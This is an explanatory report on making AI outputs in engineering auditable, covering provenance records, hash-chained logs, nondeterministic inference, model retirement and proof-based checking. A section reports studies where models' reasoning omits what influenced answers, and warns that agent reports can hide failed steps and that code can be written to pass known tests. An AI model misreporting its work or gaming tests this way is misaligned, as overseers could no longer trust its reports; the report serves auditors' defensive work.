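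An engineer who uses AI against the rules is unlikely to record the model and prompt in the project file, which makes the work harder to audit. Published figures on unauthorised use show that a ban doesn't reliably stop people from using AI. But they don't separate engineers from other professionals, or stress calculations from emails, so it is unclear how often unrecorded outputs end up in safety-critical work.

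Several reasons for not using AI are unrelated to trust. Construction respondents in the RICS survey most often cited a lack of skilled staff. CoLab Software's respondents cited untidy data, unclear ownership and the work of integrating new tools. In NCSEA's *Structural engineering report explores the future of AI adoption, workforce and teams* (2026), one leader preferred average AI inside familiar software to advanced tools that are hard to adopt. But uncertainty about accuracy was the top barrier for UpCodes' respondents, at 45%, ahead of privacy at 39% and training at 38%.

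### Which tasks the claim describes

Engineers already use AI to draft, search documents and write routine scripts, whether or not anyone keeps an audit trail. For these tasks, calling auditability a "precondition" mostly describes what should happen. Edwards and colleagues suggest that looser checks may be enough for code and documentation, because errors in them are often easy to find and correct. That reasoning doesn't extend to safety documents, where omissions are hard to spot.

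Calculations are in between. In the Omni Calculator survey, 199 of the 347 users named calculations or problem solving as a task they do with AI. Most users say they check the results, but their firms still ought to require that the work be auditable.

The claim that engineers hold back from AI for these reasons is closest to true when an AI output would decide whether a structure is strong enough or a design is safe. Organisations consistently told Edwards and colleagues that they couldn't deploy AI for mission-critical applications until verification matched the standard for traditional tools. At large aerospace companies, engineers use AI to generate candidate solutions, which people then validate. Existing rules, such as those for US reactors, explain part of this restraint because they apply whatever a designer thinks of AI. Someone also still has to take legal responsibility for the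 result.

The requirement for verifiable outputs limits what firms let AI do more than it discourages them from investing in it. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Nine in ten product engineering leaders plan to increase AI investment* (2026) reports on a survey, produced with the engineering-services vendor L&T Technology Services, of 300 US leaders at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. It describes verification and explicit human accountability as mandatory where AI informs physical products. Nine in ten of the leaders still planned to spend more on AI within two years, most commonly by up to 25%.

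## What must be recorded to trace an output to its sources?

To trace an AI output, an auditor needs to know which sources went into it, what the AI system did with them, and what people later changed or approved. Software can log most of this while the work happens, but a person still has to judge whether each source supports the number or sentence that cites it.

### What to keep for each output

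The record should identify each source down to the passage or table row. It should also give the revision, because several revisions of a design manual may be in circulation. Web pages and databases can change, so the firm needs to keep a copy of what the AI read.

The record also needs the exact version of the model, its settings and the full prompt, including standing instructions that the user may never see. Prompts can contain engineering data. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues describe a load-processing task at GKN in which the engine maker wanted all forces along one axis multiplied by a correction factor of 1.04. The agent got this factor from the task description, not the load file. Without the prompt, an auditor would find forces 4% higher than those in the source file, with no explanation.

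If the system searches documents, the record should include everything the search returned, even passages that the model didn't cite. An auditor can then tell whether the model ignored the right table or never received it.

The record of each tool call should include the function, its arguments, the result and any error messages. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require all of these, with timestamps, and store each agent-written script with its inputs and outputs.

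The record should also cover what people do with an output after the AI produces it. If an engineer replaces 880 MPa with 620 MPa by hand, an auditor will want to know who did it, when and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging human decisions in the same place as technical events. An approval would name the person responsible, the reasons, any conditions and the version it covers. If the version were not recorded, someone could edit a calculation after approval and the signature would still look valid.

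### A titanium strength with and without a source

In the bracket example, the model recalled the alloy's room-temperature strength, 880 MPa, for a part at 400 °C. In the comparison by Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, a model that queried a materials database got the correct value, 620 MPa.

The table shows a record for each answer. The question, the database call and the two strengths come from their example, and the other entries are invented.

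| Item | Recalled from training | Looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 880 MPa | 620 MPa |
| Prompt | Yield strength of Ti-6Al-4V at 400 °C? | Yield strength of Ti-6Al-4V at 400 °C? |
| Model | Model A, version 3.1, default settings | Model A, version 3.1, default settings |
| Retrieved text | None | None |
| Tool call | None | materials_db("Ti-6Al-4V", T=400, units=degC) |
| Tool result | None | 620 MPa |
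| Source | None | Materials database, release 14, row 2207 |
| Later edits | None | None |
| Check | None | Second engineer compared the output with row 2207 |
| Approval | None | Lead engineer, for bracket calculation revision B |

An auditor can see from the record that the prompt doesn't contain the recalled number, 880, and that the system made no search or tool call, so the number must have come from the model's training. The auditor can reject it for lack of a source, even without knowing that it is wrong. The auditor can then search the log for every other material property that the system supplied without a lookup. Asking the model again would prove little, since it may well give the same answer.

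The auditor can open row 2207 of the database and confirm that it contains 620 MPa. The auditor can also compare the arguments of the lookup with the load case. If the load case puts the bracket at 450 °C, the AI looked up the right alloy at the wrong temperature. The row should also show whether 620 MPa is a typical strength or the much safer value that 99% of the material exceeds. If the database's owner corrects the row ten years later, the firm can find every calculation that used it.

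### Linking the pieces with PROV

To trace an output, an auditor needs both these items and the links between them. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for describing such links.

Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain the three basic categories. An *entity* is a thing, such as a load file, a strength value or a report. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities, such as a database query. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers the engineer as well as the AI agent. In PROV's terms, the database lookup becomes:

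- strength value → *wasGeneratedBy* → database query
- database query → *used* → row 2207, release 14
- database query → *wasAssociatedWith* → AI agent
- AI agent → *actedOnBehalfOf* → engineer
- safety factor → *wasDerivedFrom* → strength value

The links point back in time. An auditor can follow them from the safety factor to row 2207, or in reverse from the row to everything that depends on it. A revised file counts as a new entity with a link to the old one, so earlier results stay linked to the version they used.

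PROV predates modern language models, and *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance models like it don't specify how to represent prompts, corrections, rejected suggestions or human validation. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds categories for the prompt, the model and its settings, each call to the model, the response, and the tool run that relied on that response.

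The scheme was applied to a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the part, a physics model predicts the effect of several control settings, another routine scores them, and a language model picks one. Each decision influences the next, and a print can run to thousands of layers, so one bad answer can affect many later layers. With PROV links, an engineer can trace a bad layer back to the prompt and response behind it, then forward to the other layers that response affected. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

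### How to tell whether someone has altered the log

An outside auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has rewritten the log. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short value that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the record includes a hash of row 2207, an auditor can recompute it and see whether the row has changed.

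Hashing each log entry separately offers little protection, because anyone who can edit an entry can also replace its hash. Ojewale and colleagues therefore include the previous hash in each new one:

hᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ followed by hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 1 is the engineer's question, entry 2 is the answer of 880 MPa, entry 3 is a checker's objection and entry 4 is an approval. If someone later changes entry 2 to 620 MPa, the entry no longer matches its hash, h₂. If they replace h₂ as well, h₃ no longer matches, because the software computed it from the old h₂. An auditor who recalculates the chain from the start will find the first mismatch.

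Someone with full control of the log can get around this by recomputing every later hash, which takes a computer a moment. They can also delete the last few entries, because the shorter chain is still valid. Detecting either change requires a copy of the latest hash that they can't alter. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services. An engineering firm could also print the final hash on the signed calculation sheet that goes to document control.

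To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues allow a log to contain a hash of a prompt instead of its text. An auditor can then check whether a prompt in the firm's files is the original, but can't recover the prompt from the hash if the firm has lost it. For a safety calculation on a confidential project, it makes more sense to keep the full text and restrict who can read it.

Protection against tampering seems to be rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing AI agents and found that the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems don't report any. An ordinary log is good enough for developers debugging their own system, but it is much weaker evidence for an auditor, who has to trust whoever holds it. Even a protected log can contain false entries, because a hash only shows that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote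 it.

### The evidence contract

*From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, describes a system that tracks provenance from source documents through to a finished draft. The system writes sections of a safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a small research reactor at Idaho State University, from about 140 documents, including old scans, licence amendments and spreadsheets.

The software splits each document into passages along its headings and treats tables and figures as separate items. It gives each passage, table and figure an *evidence contract* that records the document's name, the location within it, the time the system read it in and a hash of the content. A registry tracks amendments and marks the newest version of a document as active and older ones as superseded. The search uses superseded versions only when the active ones don't provide enough evidence.

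For each section of the report, the search selects relevant passages, and the software bundles them with their evidence contracts. The language model sees only this bundle. It is instructed to cite a passage for every factual claim and to insert a visible marker where the evidence doesn't cover a required topic. The system keeps the draft with its citations as the audit record and makes a clean copy for reading. A reviewer can follow a sentence's citation to the passage and then to the original page.

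*ContextNest* (2026) has a similar aim, which is to record the documents behind an AI interaction, their authors and any later tampering.

The evidence contract covers sources but not the model's version or prompt, which a firm would have to log separately. The hash applies to the extracted content, so if the software misreads a digit in a scanned table, the hash will match the wrong digit. The firm therefore still needs the original scan.

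### Facts learned in training have no traceable source

Mandelli and colleagues want the model to take its facts from the reactor's documents and supply only the wording. The main reason to require this is that nobody can reliably trace a fact that a model learned in training. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters to improve the model's text predictions, and each document changes many of them slightly. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail* that the parameters do not link back to the training data by default, and that major developers keep their data secret.

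Open training data would be of limited help in tracing a recalled number. FineWeb, a public dataset of web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens. An auditor who searched it would probably find many pages that give 880 MPa for this alloy, but couldn't tell which of them, if any, led to the model's answer. A firm that needs provenance should take every important number from a document or a tool, and look up any number the model recalls.

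### A citation may not support its sentence

In one of the reactor drafts, the AI described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the AGN-201M uses low-enriched uranium. The search had returned general guidance written for other types of reactor. A reviewer who followed a citation to that guidance would find a real passage, but it would not be about the AGN-201M.

The system has a check for unsupported sentences, but it would probably miss this kind of error. It compares each sentence with all the passages in the bundle and flags it if the best similarity score is below 0.30. The score measures how close two texts are in meaning, and "the fuel is highly enriched uranium" is very close to "the fuel is low-enriched uranium". A sentence can also pass by matching a passage it doesn't cite. A second language model can judge whether the evidence contradicts a sentence, but this step is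 optional and covers only sentences the similarity check has flagged.

Poor citations are common elsewhere too. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) found that about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. That model is now old, and current ones may do better.

Wang and colleagues distinguish what software can observe from what has to be inferred. Software can log that it gave the model a passage, but a citation is only the model's claim about where a statement came from. A person or another model has to judge whether the passage supports the statement.

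An investigator can also test whether the passage influenced the answer by changing the source and running the system again, several times because outputs vary. If an altered copy of the database returns 600 MPa and the AI still answers 620 MPa, it probably isn't using the lookup. For accepting one calculation, whether the source supports the answer matters more than whether it influenced it. If the correct row contains 620 MPa, the number is sound even if the model recalled it from training. Influence becomes more important when a firm wants to know whether it can rely on the system next time.

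### The AI's own account of its work

Many models generate reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues warn that this reasoning trace is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its answer. Readers might mistake the trace, or the written report that agents often finish with, for an audit record.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the computation that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

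Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may have different rates, but an auditor can't assume that a reasoning trace mentions everything that affected the answer.

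An agent's final report has the same weakness because the model generates it the same way. An engineer who reads only the summary of a stress analysis may not learn that a step failed or never ran.

Reasoning traces and reports are still worth keeping because they can show an investigator where to look. An assumption of room temperature in the trace for the bracket would make the error easy to find, but the investigator has to check the temperature even if the trace doesn't mention it. Claims about actions are easier to verify. When an agent reports that it checked the strength against the database, the log should contain the query and its result.

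### Is there a common format?

As of late 2026, no common format exists for recording the provenance of individual AI outputs. PROV provides general terms, but Wang and colleagues found that few formats combine reasoning, retrieved text, tool calls, claims and final answers. Some of the missing links between these items are also hard to standardise, because careful people can disagree about whether a passage contributed to an answer.

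Work on logging formats is further along. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing standard names for the steps an AI agent takes. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues suggest using it to send their agent's logs to a monitoring platform. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". Boyu Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project had moved this work to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August.

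ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is also close to completion. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached its final draft. The standard bears on logging duties under EU law. It includes an information model for logged events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. An event log can show that a system retrieved a document without showing which sentence of the output relied on it.

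For images and other media, C2PA is a more established way to attach signed information about a file's origin. *AI Identity* (2026) cites OpenAI's use of C2PA metadata in DALL·E 3 images as an example. This information can help an auditor identify the system that made a file, but it doesn't show the source of a value in the file, such as a yield strength.

For now, a firm has to choose its own format and make sure its suppliers' records fit it. But *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies from several sectors, observes that organisations routinely deploy language models without a traceable record of how the models produced a given output.

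## Must an AI give the same answer twice?

A hosted AI service often gives a different answer when an auditor reruns a prompt, even if the settings, the model version and everything else are unchanged. Most engineering work doesn't require the same answer twice, provided that someone has checked the original output and the firm has kept it in a form that works without the AI.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

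The most familiar cause is the random draw that picks each token. The draw depends on a score, called a *logit*, that the model computes for every candidate. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how much the draw favours high scores:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and one scores a point higher than the other. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At zero, by convention, it always takes the top score.

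A temperature of zero should therefore give the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, because the logits themselves vary slightly between runs. Computers store most numbers as *floating-point* values with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn
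- 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up

Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals, though the exact sum is zero.

Numerical differences between runs of the same request usually come from changes in the *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is small, the software may split each long sum between several cores of the graphics processor (GPU) to keep them all busy, whereas with a large batch it can give each core whole sums. Either method repeats exactly, but they add the numbers in different orders. Which one a user gets depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. People often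 blame the unpredictable order in which GPU cores may finish their work, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is not the main cause. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

Other things vary besides batch size. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that a server may process a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Some models send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. According to *DiFR* (2025), other users' requests can affect which experts are used.

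These rounding differences change the next token only when two candidates are almost tied, which is rare. Once one token changes, the model continues from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests one at a time and then on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens in the two outputs matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. Long outputs are therefore much less repeatable than short ones. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a ten-token answer would repeat 99% of the time, and a 5,000-token report less than 1% of the time.

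### One fix and what it costs

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

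The fix is to make the GPU code *batch-invariant*, meaning it adds up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix also slows the model down. In a separate test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 short requests normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement.

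Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version that same September. The slowdown can also affect people who don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues found that adding one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones forced the whole batch through the slower code, which cut output to about 415 tokens a second, from 931 with eleven ordinary requests.

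Newer methods try to avoid this. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recompute it in fixed-size blocks and go back wherever a token differs. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the existing GPU code for most operations and pads batches to a constant shape.

As of late 2026, support for deterministic output is patchy. SGLang's deterministic mode is off by default, but it can repeat answers even at temperatures above zero by fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random draws. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its deterministic mode as a beta feature. Qin and colleagues tested both programs on a single GPU. When running Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups gave identical logits in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every kind of test. vLLM's list of tested models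 includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so a firm should check that its model is on the list.

Qin and colleagues built an alternative and used formal proofs to show that its logits don't depend on the server's workload. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. The guarantee also assumes a fixed model and configuration. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may change the result.

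An engineer who uses a hosted model can't switch any of this on. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but promised only to try to make outputs repeatable. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration match. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, so users of that version can't set it to zero.

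### When the model itself changes

A provider can also change which model a name refers to. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 November 2026 the company updated the model behind "chat-latest" and plans to keep updating it regularly. The company announced the change, but an engineering script that uses this name would keep running on the new model with no warning. To avoid this, a firm can *pin* a version by requesting a specific release, often one with a date in its name.

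A pinned model version is available only until the provider retires it. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu et al., 2026) describes a trial at Idaho National Laboratory in which a Microsoft tool used GPT-4o to draft a chapter of a reactor safety document. The report is dated 27 February 2026, and Microsoft's government cloud, which hosted the model, was due to retire it on 31 March. The expected replacement was GPT-5.1, and the settings the team had explored with GPT-4o may not suit it.

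The exact version of the drafting tool was also hard to specify. It was a pre-release product without version numbers, so Sinha Roy and colleagues identified it by the date they copied its code, 23 January. They describe its output as neither reproducible nor predictable. An auditor a year later could still compare the chapter with its source documents, but could not count on running the same system again.

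The name "GPT-4o" would not be enough to identify the model either, because it covers more than one release. Microsoft lists another from November 2024, with a retirement date of 1 October 2026.

Such short lifetimes are normal. Microsoft retires models in its government cloud 18 months after their commercial launch. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and it retired the 5 August 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after that date. An aircraft can stay in service for decades, so a model that helped design it will almost certainly be retired before the last questions about the design arise.

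Requests to Anthropic's models fail once the models are retired, which is inconvenient but obvious. An automatic upgrade is riskier because the change can go unnoticed. *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API* quotes a Microsoft notice to customers that GPT-4o deployments with automatic upgrades would move to GPT-5.1 in the weeks before retirement. For safety-related work, a firm should turn off such upgrades and let the request fail.

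### How similar do two answers have to be?

"The same answer" can mean four different things, and engineers rarely need the strictest of them.

**Identical bits** means that every character and digit matches. Engineers need this when they release embedded code, because the file loaded into the controller has to be the one that people reviewed and tested. The AI doesn't have to be able to write that file again. Identical outputs from the AI are mainly useful for debugging and controlled experiments, where an engineer changes one thing and wants to be sure that nothing else caused the difference.

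**Equal numbers within a tolerance** is the sensible standard for calculations. If two scripts put the stress in the bracket at 450.00 and 449.98 MPa, the difference has no engineering meaning. Even a conventional solver's results can differ in the last digits when it runs on another computer. The tolerance has to be tighter when a result is close to its limit. At 400 °C the bracket's allowable stress is 620 / 1.5 = 413 MPa. A 1% difference is harmless at 288 MPa but could change a pass into a fail at 412 MPa.

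**Different but equally valid solutions** are fine for designs, scripts and the wording of requirements. One run might suggest making the bracket 25 mm deep, which reduces the stress to 288 MPa. Another might keep the depth at 20 mm and widen the bracket from 40 to 60 mm, which gives 300 MPa. Both satisfy the strength requirement, but an engineer has to check each one, since approval of the first design doesn't cover the second. The pass^k measure also allows different solutions, because it tests whether every run succeeds, not whether the runs match.

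**A traceable difference** means that the runs disagree and someone can find out why. This matters most for safety documents. Suppose one run lists 12 hazards, and a second lists 11 of those and one new one. If all 13 are real, each list is missing one, and calling the lists equally valid would hide that. An engineer should compare the two logs to see whether, for example, the search in one run returned an old revision of a manual. If the prompts, sources and model version all match, the remaining possible causes are random sampling, rounding and a change on the provider's side, which the firm usually can't tell apart.

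| Engineering use | Standard that fits |
|---|---|
| Stress results and load files | Equal within a tolerance |
| Analysis scripts | Equally valid when drafted, then equal within a tolerance when rerun |
| Embedded code | Equally valid when drafted, then identical bits for the released file |
| Requirements and design concepts | Equally valid, with a separate check of each |
| Hazard analyses and safety reports | Traceable difference |
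| Investigating an AI system's error | Traceable difference, and identical bits if possible |

### Which remedy lasts?

Pinning a model version is easy and prevents surprises during a project. It doesn't make answers identical, because the batch size still varies, and it stops working once that version is retired.

A firm that holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, doesn't depend on a provider's schedule. It can also process one request at a time or use a deterministic mode. The weights are easy to store, since the 235 billion parameters of Qwen3-235B take up about 470 GB at two bytes each. Keeping a compatible GPU, its drivers and the right software working for 20 years is much harder. This remedy is also limited to models whose developers release the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models publicly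 available again at some point, but an auditor can't rely on that.

With re-evaluation, a firm accepts that models will change. Before switching, it runs its test cases on the new model and compares the results with the old ones. Microsoft says its government clouds typically offer only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. A firm using these clouds that wants to show 99% reliability again therefore has about a month to run at least 299 varied cases and confirm every answer. Re-evaluation helps the firm decide whether to trust the new model on future work, but it can't reproduce what the old model did.

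For calculations, the most durable remedy is to archive the script the AI wrote, along with its inputs and software versions, so that an engineer can rerun it years later without any AI. The script may need old software libraries, but engineering firms already have this problem with their other programs.

Archiving works less well when the AI makes decisions during the work, as in the metal-printing workflow where a language model picks settings for each layer. The firm can save the chosen settings and replay them, but it can't find out what the model would have chosen if a sensor had given a different reading. A safety report has nothing to rerun, but the firm can archive its text and the sources a reviewer needs to check it.

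### Does an audit need a repeatable AI?

Some researchers treat repeatability as a condition for accountability. Gond and colleagues list auditing among the tasks that require deterministic output. Qin and colleagues note that without deterministic output, an operator can't reproduce a single request independently of the server's load at the time. If an investigator can't make the AI repeat an error, it is hard to show what caused the error or that a fix has worked.

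Errors are hard to investigate when an AI's answers vary between runs. Suppose an AI uses the room-temperature strength for a hot part in one run out of 50. An investigator who reruns the prompt once has a 98% chance of not seeing the error, and would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After changing the prompt, the investigator would need another 149 error-free runs to show with 95% confidence that the error rate had dropped below 2%. With a fully repeatable system and the original seed, one run would reproduce the error, and the investigator could then change the prompt, the sources and the settings one at a time.

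But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, like the bracket's 880 MPa, and an engineer may mistake agreement between runs for confirmation. Qin and colleagues say that their definition of determinism doesn't cover correctness, so a system could meet it and still compute something other than what the model's design prescribes.

Fixing the seed can make testing less informative. Ten deterministic runs with the same prompt and seed are one test repeated ten times, so they will probably miss an error that appears with one seed in 50. Testers should vary the seed and record each one, so that they can see the range of answers and still reproduce any failure.

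An audit of a finished calculation does not depend on the system that produced it. The Savannah River procedure requires a file from which someone else can repeat the analysis, but it does not require the original engineer to be able to write the same pages again. A bracket calculation that includes its formula, inputs and sources can meet that requirement whether a person or an AI wrote it, even after the model has been retired.

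Repeatability matters most after an error has got through. From the log, a firm can see that the model supplied a wrong strength value without looking it up, and which other calculations need correcting. To learn how often the model makes this mistake, or which wording of the prompt triggers it, the firm needs to run the same model again. A firm that uses one AI system on many safety-critical parts therefore has good reason to prefer a model whose weights it can keep.

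## How can an output be checked without trusting the AI that made it?

Many engineering answers take far less work to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only a minute. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, an AI or a lucky guess, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the producer.

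In design work, checking a solution is often easier than finding it. If a steel frame has ten members and each could be any of 20 standard sections, there are 20¹⁰ possible frames, or about ten trillion. An AI may need a long search to find a light frame that is strong enough, but an engineer can check the proposed frame's strength by running a stress solver once. The work needed for a check depends on the claim, though. Confirming that no lighter frame would be strong enough could take as much work as the original search.

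### Two errors in a beam

Suppose a steel beam spans 6 m and carries a uniform load of 10 kN/m. It is simply supported, meaning that the supports hold up its ends but let them rotate. The total load is 60 kN, so by symmetry each support provides a reaction of 30 kN. The bending moment, which determines how strong the beam has to be, is greatest at the middle:

M = wL²/8 = (10 × 6²) / 8 = 45 kNm

An AI reports the correct reactions but the wrong maximum moment, 54 kNm. Quick checks don't catch the error, because the units are right and the reactions add up to the total load. The figure isn't absurd either, since it is below the 90 kNm that the whole 60 kN would give if concentrated at the middle.

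Recalculation does catch it. An engineer can consider the left half of the beam, where the support pushes up with 30 kN at 3 m from the middle, and 30 kN of load pushes down at an average distance of 1.5 m:

M = 30 × 3 − 30 × 1.5 = 45 kNm

The engineer can reject the figure without knowing whether the AI swapped two digits or added an unreported 20% safety margin to the load.

Now suppose the AI took a load of 10 kN/m from an old drawing, but the true load is 15 kN/m. Its answer of 45 kNm passes every check of the arithmetic, and an established solver given 10 kN/m will also return 45 kNm. The true moment is 67.5 kNm, which is 50% higher and would use up a safety factor of 1.5. Someone has to compare the load with the current drawing to find this error.

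### Which checks remove the most trust?

The strongest checks would work even if the AI were completely unreliable. The table ranks the main methods from weakest to strongest on that basis.

| Method | What it covers | What the reviewer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensional and physical checks | One answer, for gross errors | Most of the calculation |
| Recalculation in an established solver | One answer | The solver, the inputs and the model of the structure |
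| Tests | Code, on the chosen inputs | Its behaviour on every other input |
| Static analysis | Code, on all inputs, for certain kinds of defect | The analyser and the program's logic |
| Machine-checked proof | Code, on all inputs, for a stated property | The specification, the checker and the model of the computer |

A dimensional check would detect a missing square on h in the bracket formula, σ = 6FL/(bh²), because the result would be in newtons per millimetre instead of newtons per square millimetre. The check would miss a wrong coefficient, such as 4 instead of 6.

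Recalculating a single number is usually enough to check its arithmetic. Tests, static analysis and proof matter more when an AI writes code that people will run on many inputs. Some tests don't require known answers. If a script calculates beam moments, doubling the load should double the result and doubling the span should quadruple it. A script that wrongly divides by 6 instead of 8 would still pass both tests, so the engineer also needs a few cases with known answers. The AI shouldn't see these cases in advance, because it could write code that handles them and little else.

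Static analysis examines code without running it. It can follow every path through a program and flag defects such as division by zero, but it has little basis for flagging valid code that does the wrong thing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes faults of both kinds in programs written by students. One student forgot to set a function's result on one path, which a modern analyser would normally flag. Another typed y[i] where the program needed y[j], which an analyser would not flag because both are valid expressions.

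The second fault caused 1,297 failures in a million runs. At that rate, it had about a 77% chance of going undetected in the 200 acceptance tests that each program had to pass.

Programmers call a mistake like y[i] a logic bug because the software runs normally but breaks an unwritten rule about what it should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs and reports that the simplest worked best.

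### How a proof of AI-written code works

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every case instead of testing a sample. It requires a specification, a proof and a checker, and its result always depends on some assumptions.

Take a function that receives a load w and a span L and returns wL²/8. The *specification* states what the function must do. Here it could require the result to be at least as large as the bending moment at every point along the beam. At a distance x from one support, the moment is wx(L − x)/2, so the specification becomes:

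wL²/8 ≥ wx(L − x)/2, for all w ≥ 0, L > 0 and 0 ≤ x ≤ L

The *proof* has to show that this holds for every load, span and position. Subtracting the right side from the left gives:

wL²/8 − wx(L − x)/2 = (w/2)(x − L/2)²

A square is never negative, so the inequality always holds. Spotting this identity takes some insight, but checking it only takes multiplying out the brackets.

The *checker* is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a fixed set of logical rules. Rocq and Lean, two widely used systems, are each built around such a checker, called a kernel. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models well because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to read the successful proof or know how many attempts failed.

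The *assumptions* are the statements the proof relies on without proving them. This proof assumes that w and L are exact numbers, although a computer rounds them, and that the beam is simply supported with a uniform load. The specification is also too weak, because a function that returned wL², eight times the true maximum, would satisfy it. A better specification would also require the result to equal the moment somewhere on the beam.

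### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Proofs of real software used to take specialists years. For example, seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Until recently, language models offered little help. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* compares models released up to April 2026 on 20 coding tasks. The share of tasks where their code passed the tests was 75 to 95 percentage points higher than the share where they could prove the specification.

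In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

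In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) started with *fuzz harnesses*, which many open-source projects already have. A fuzz harness is a short program that feeds random data into a library to see whether it crashes. The team compiled each harness and its library into one program, and software generated a specification stating, in essence, that the program never crashes. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

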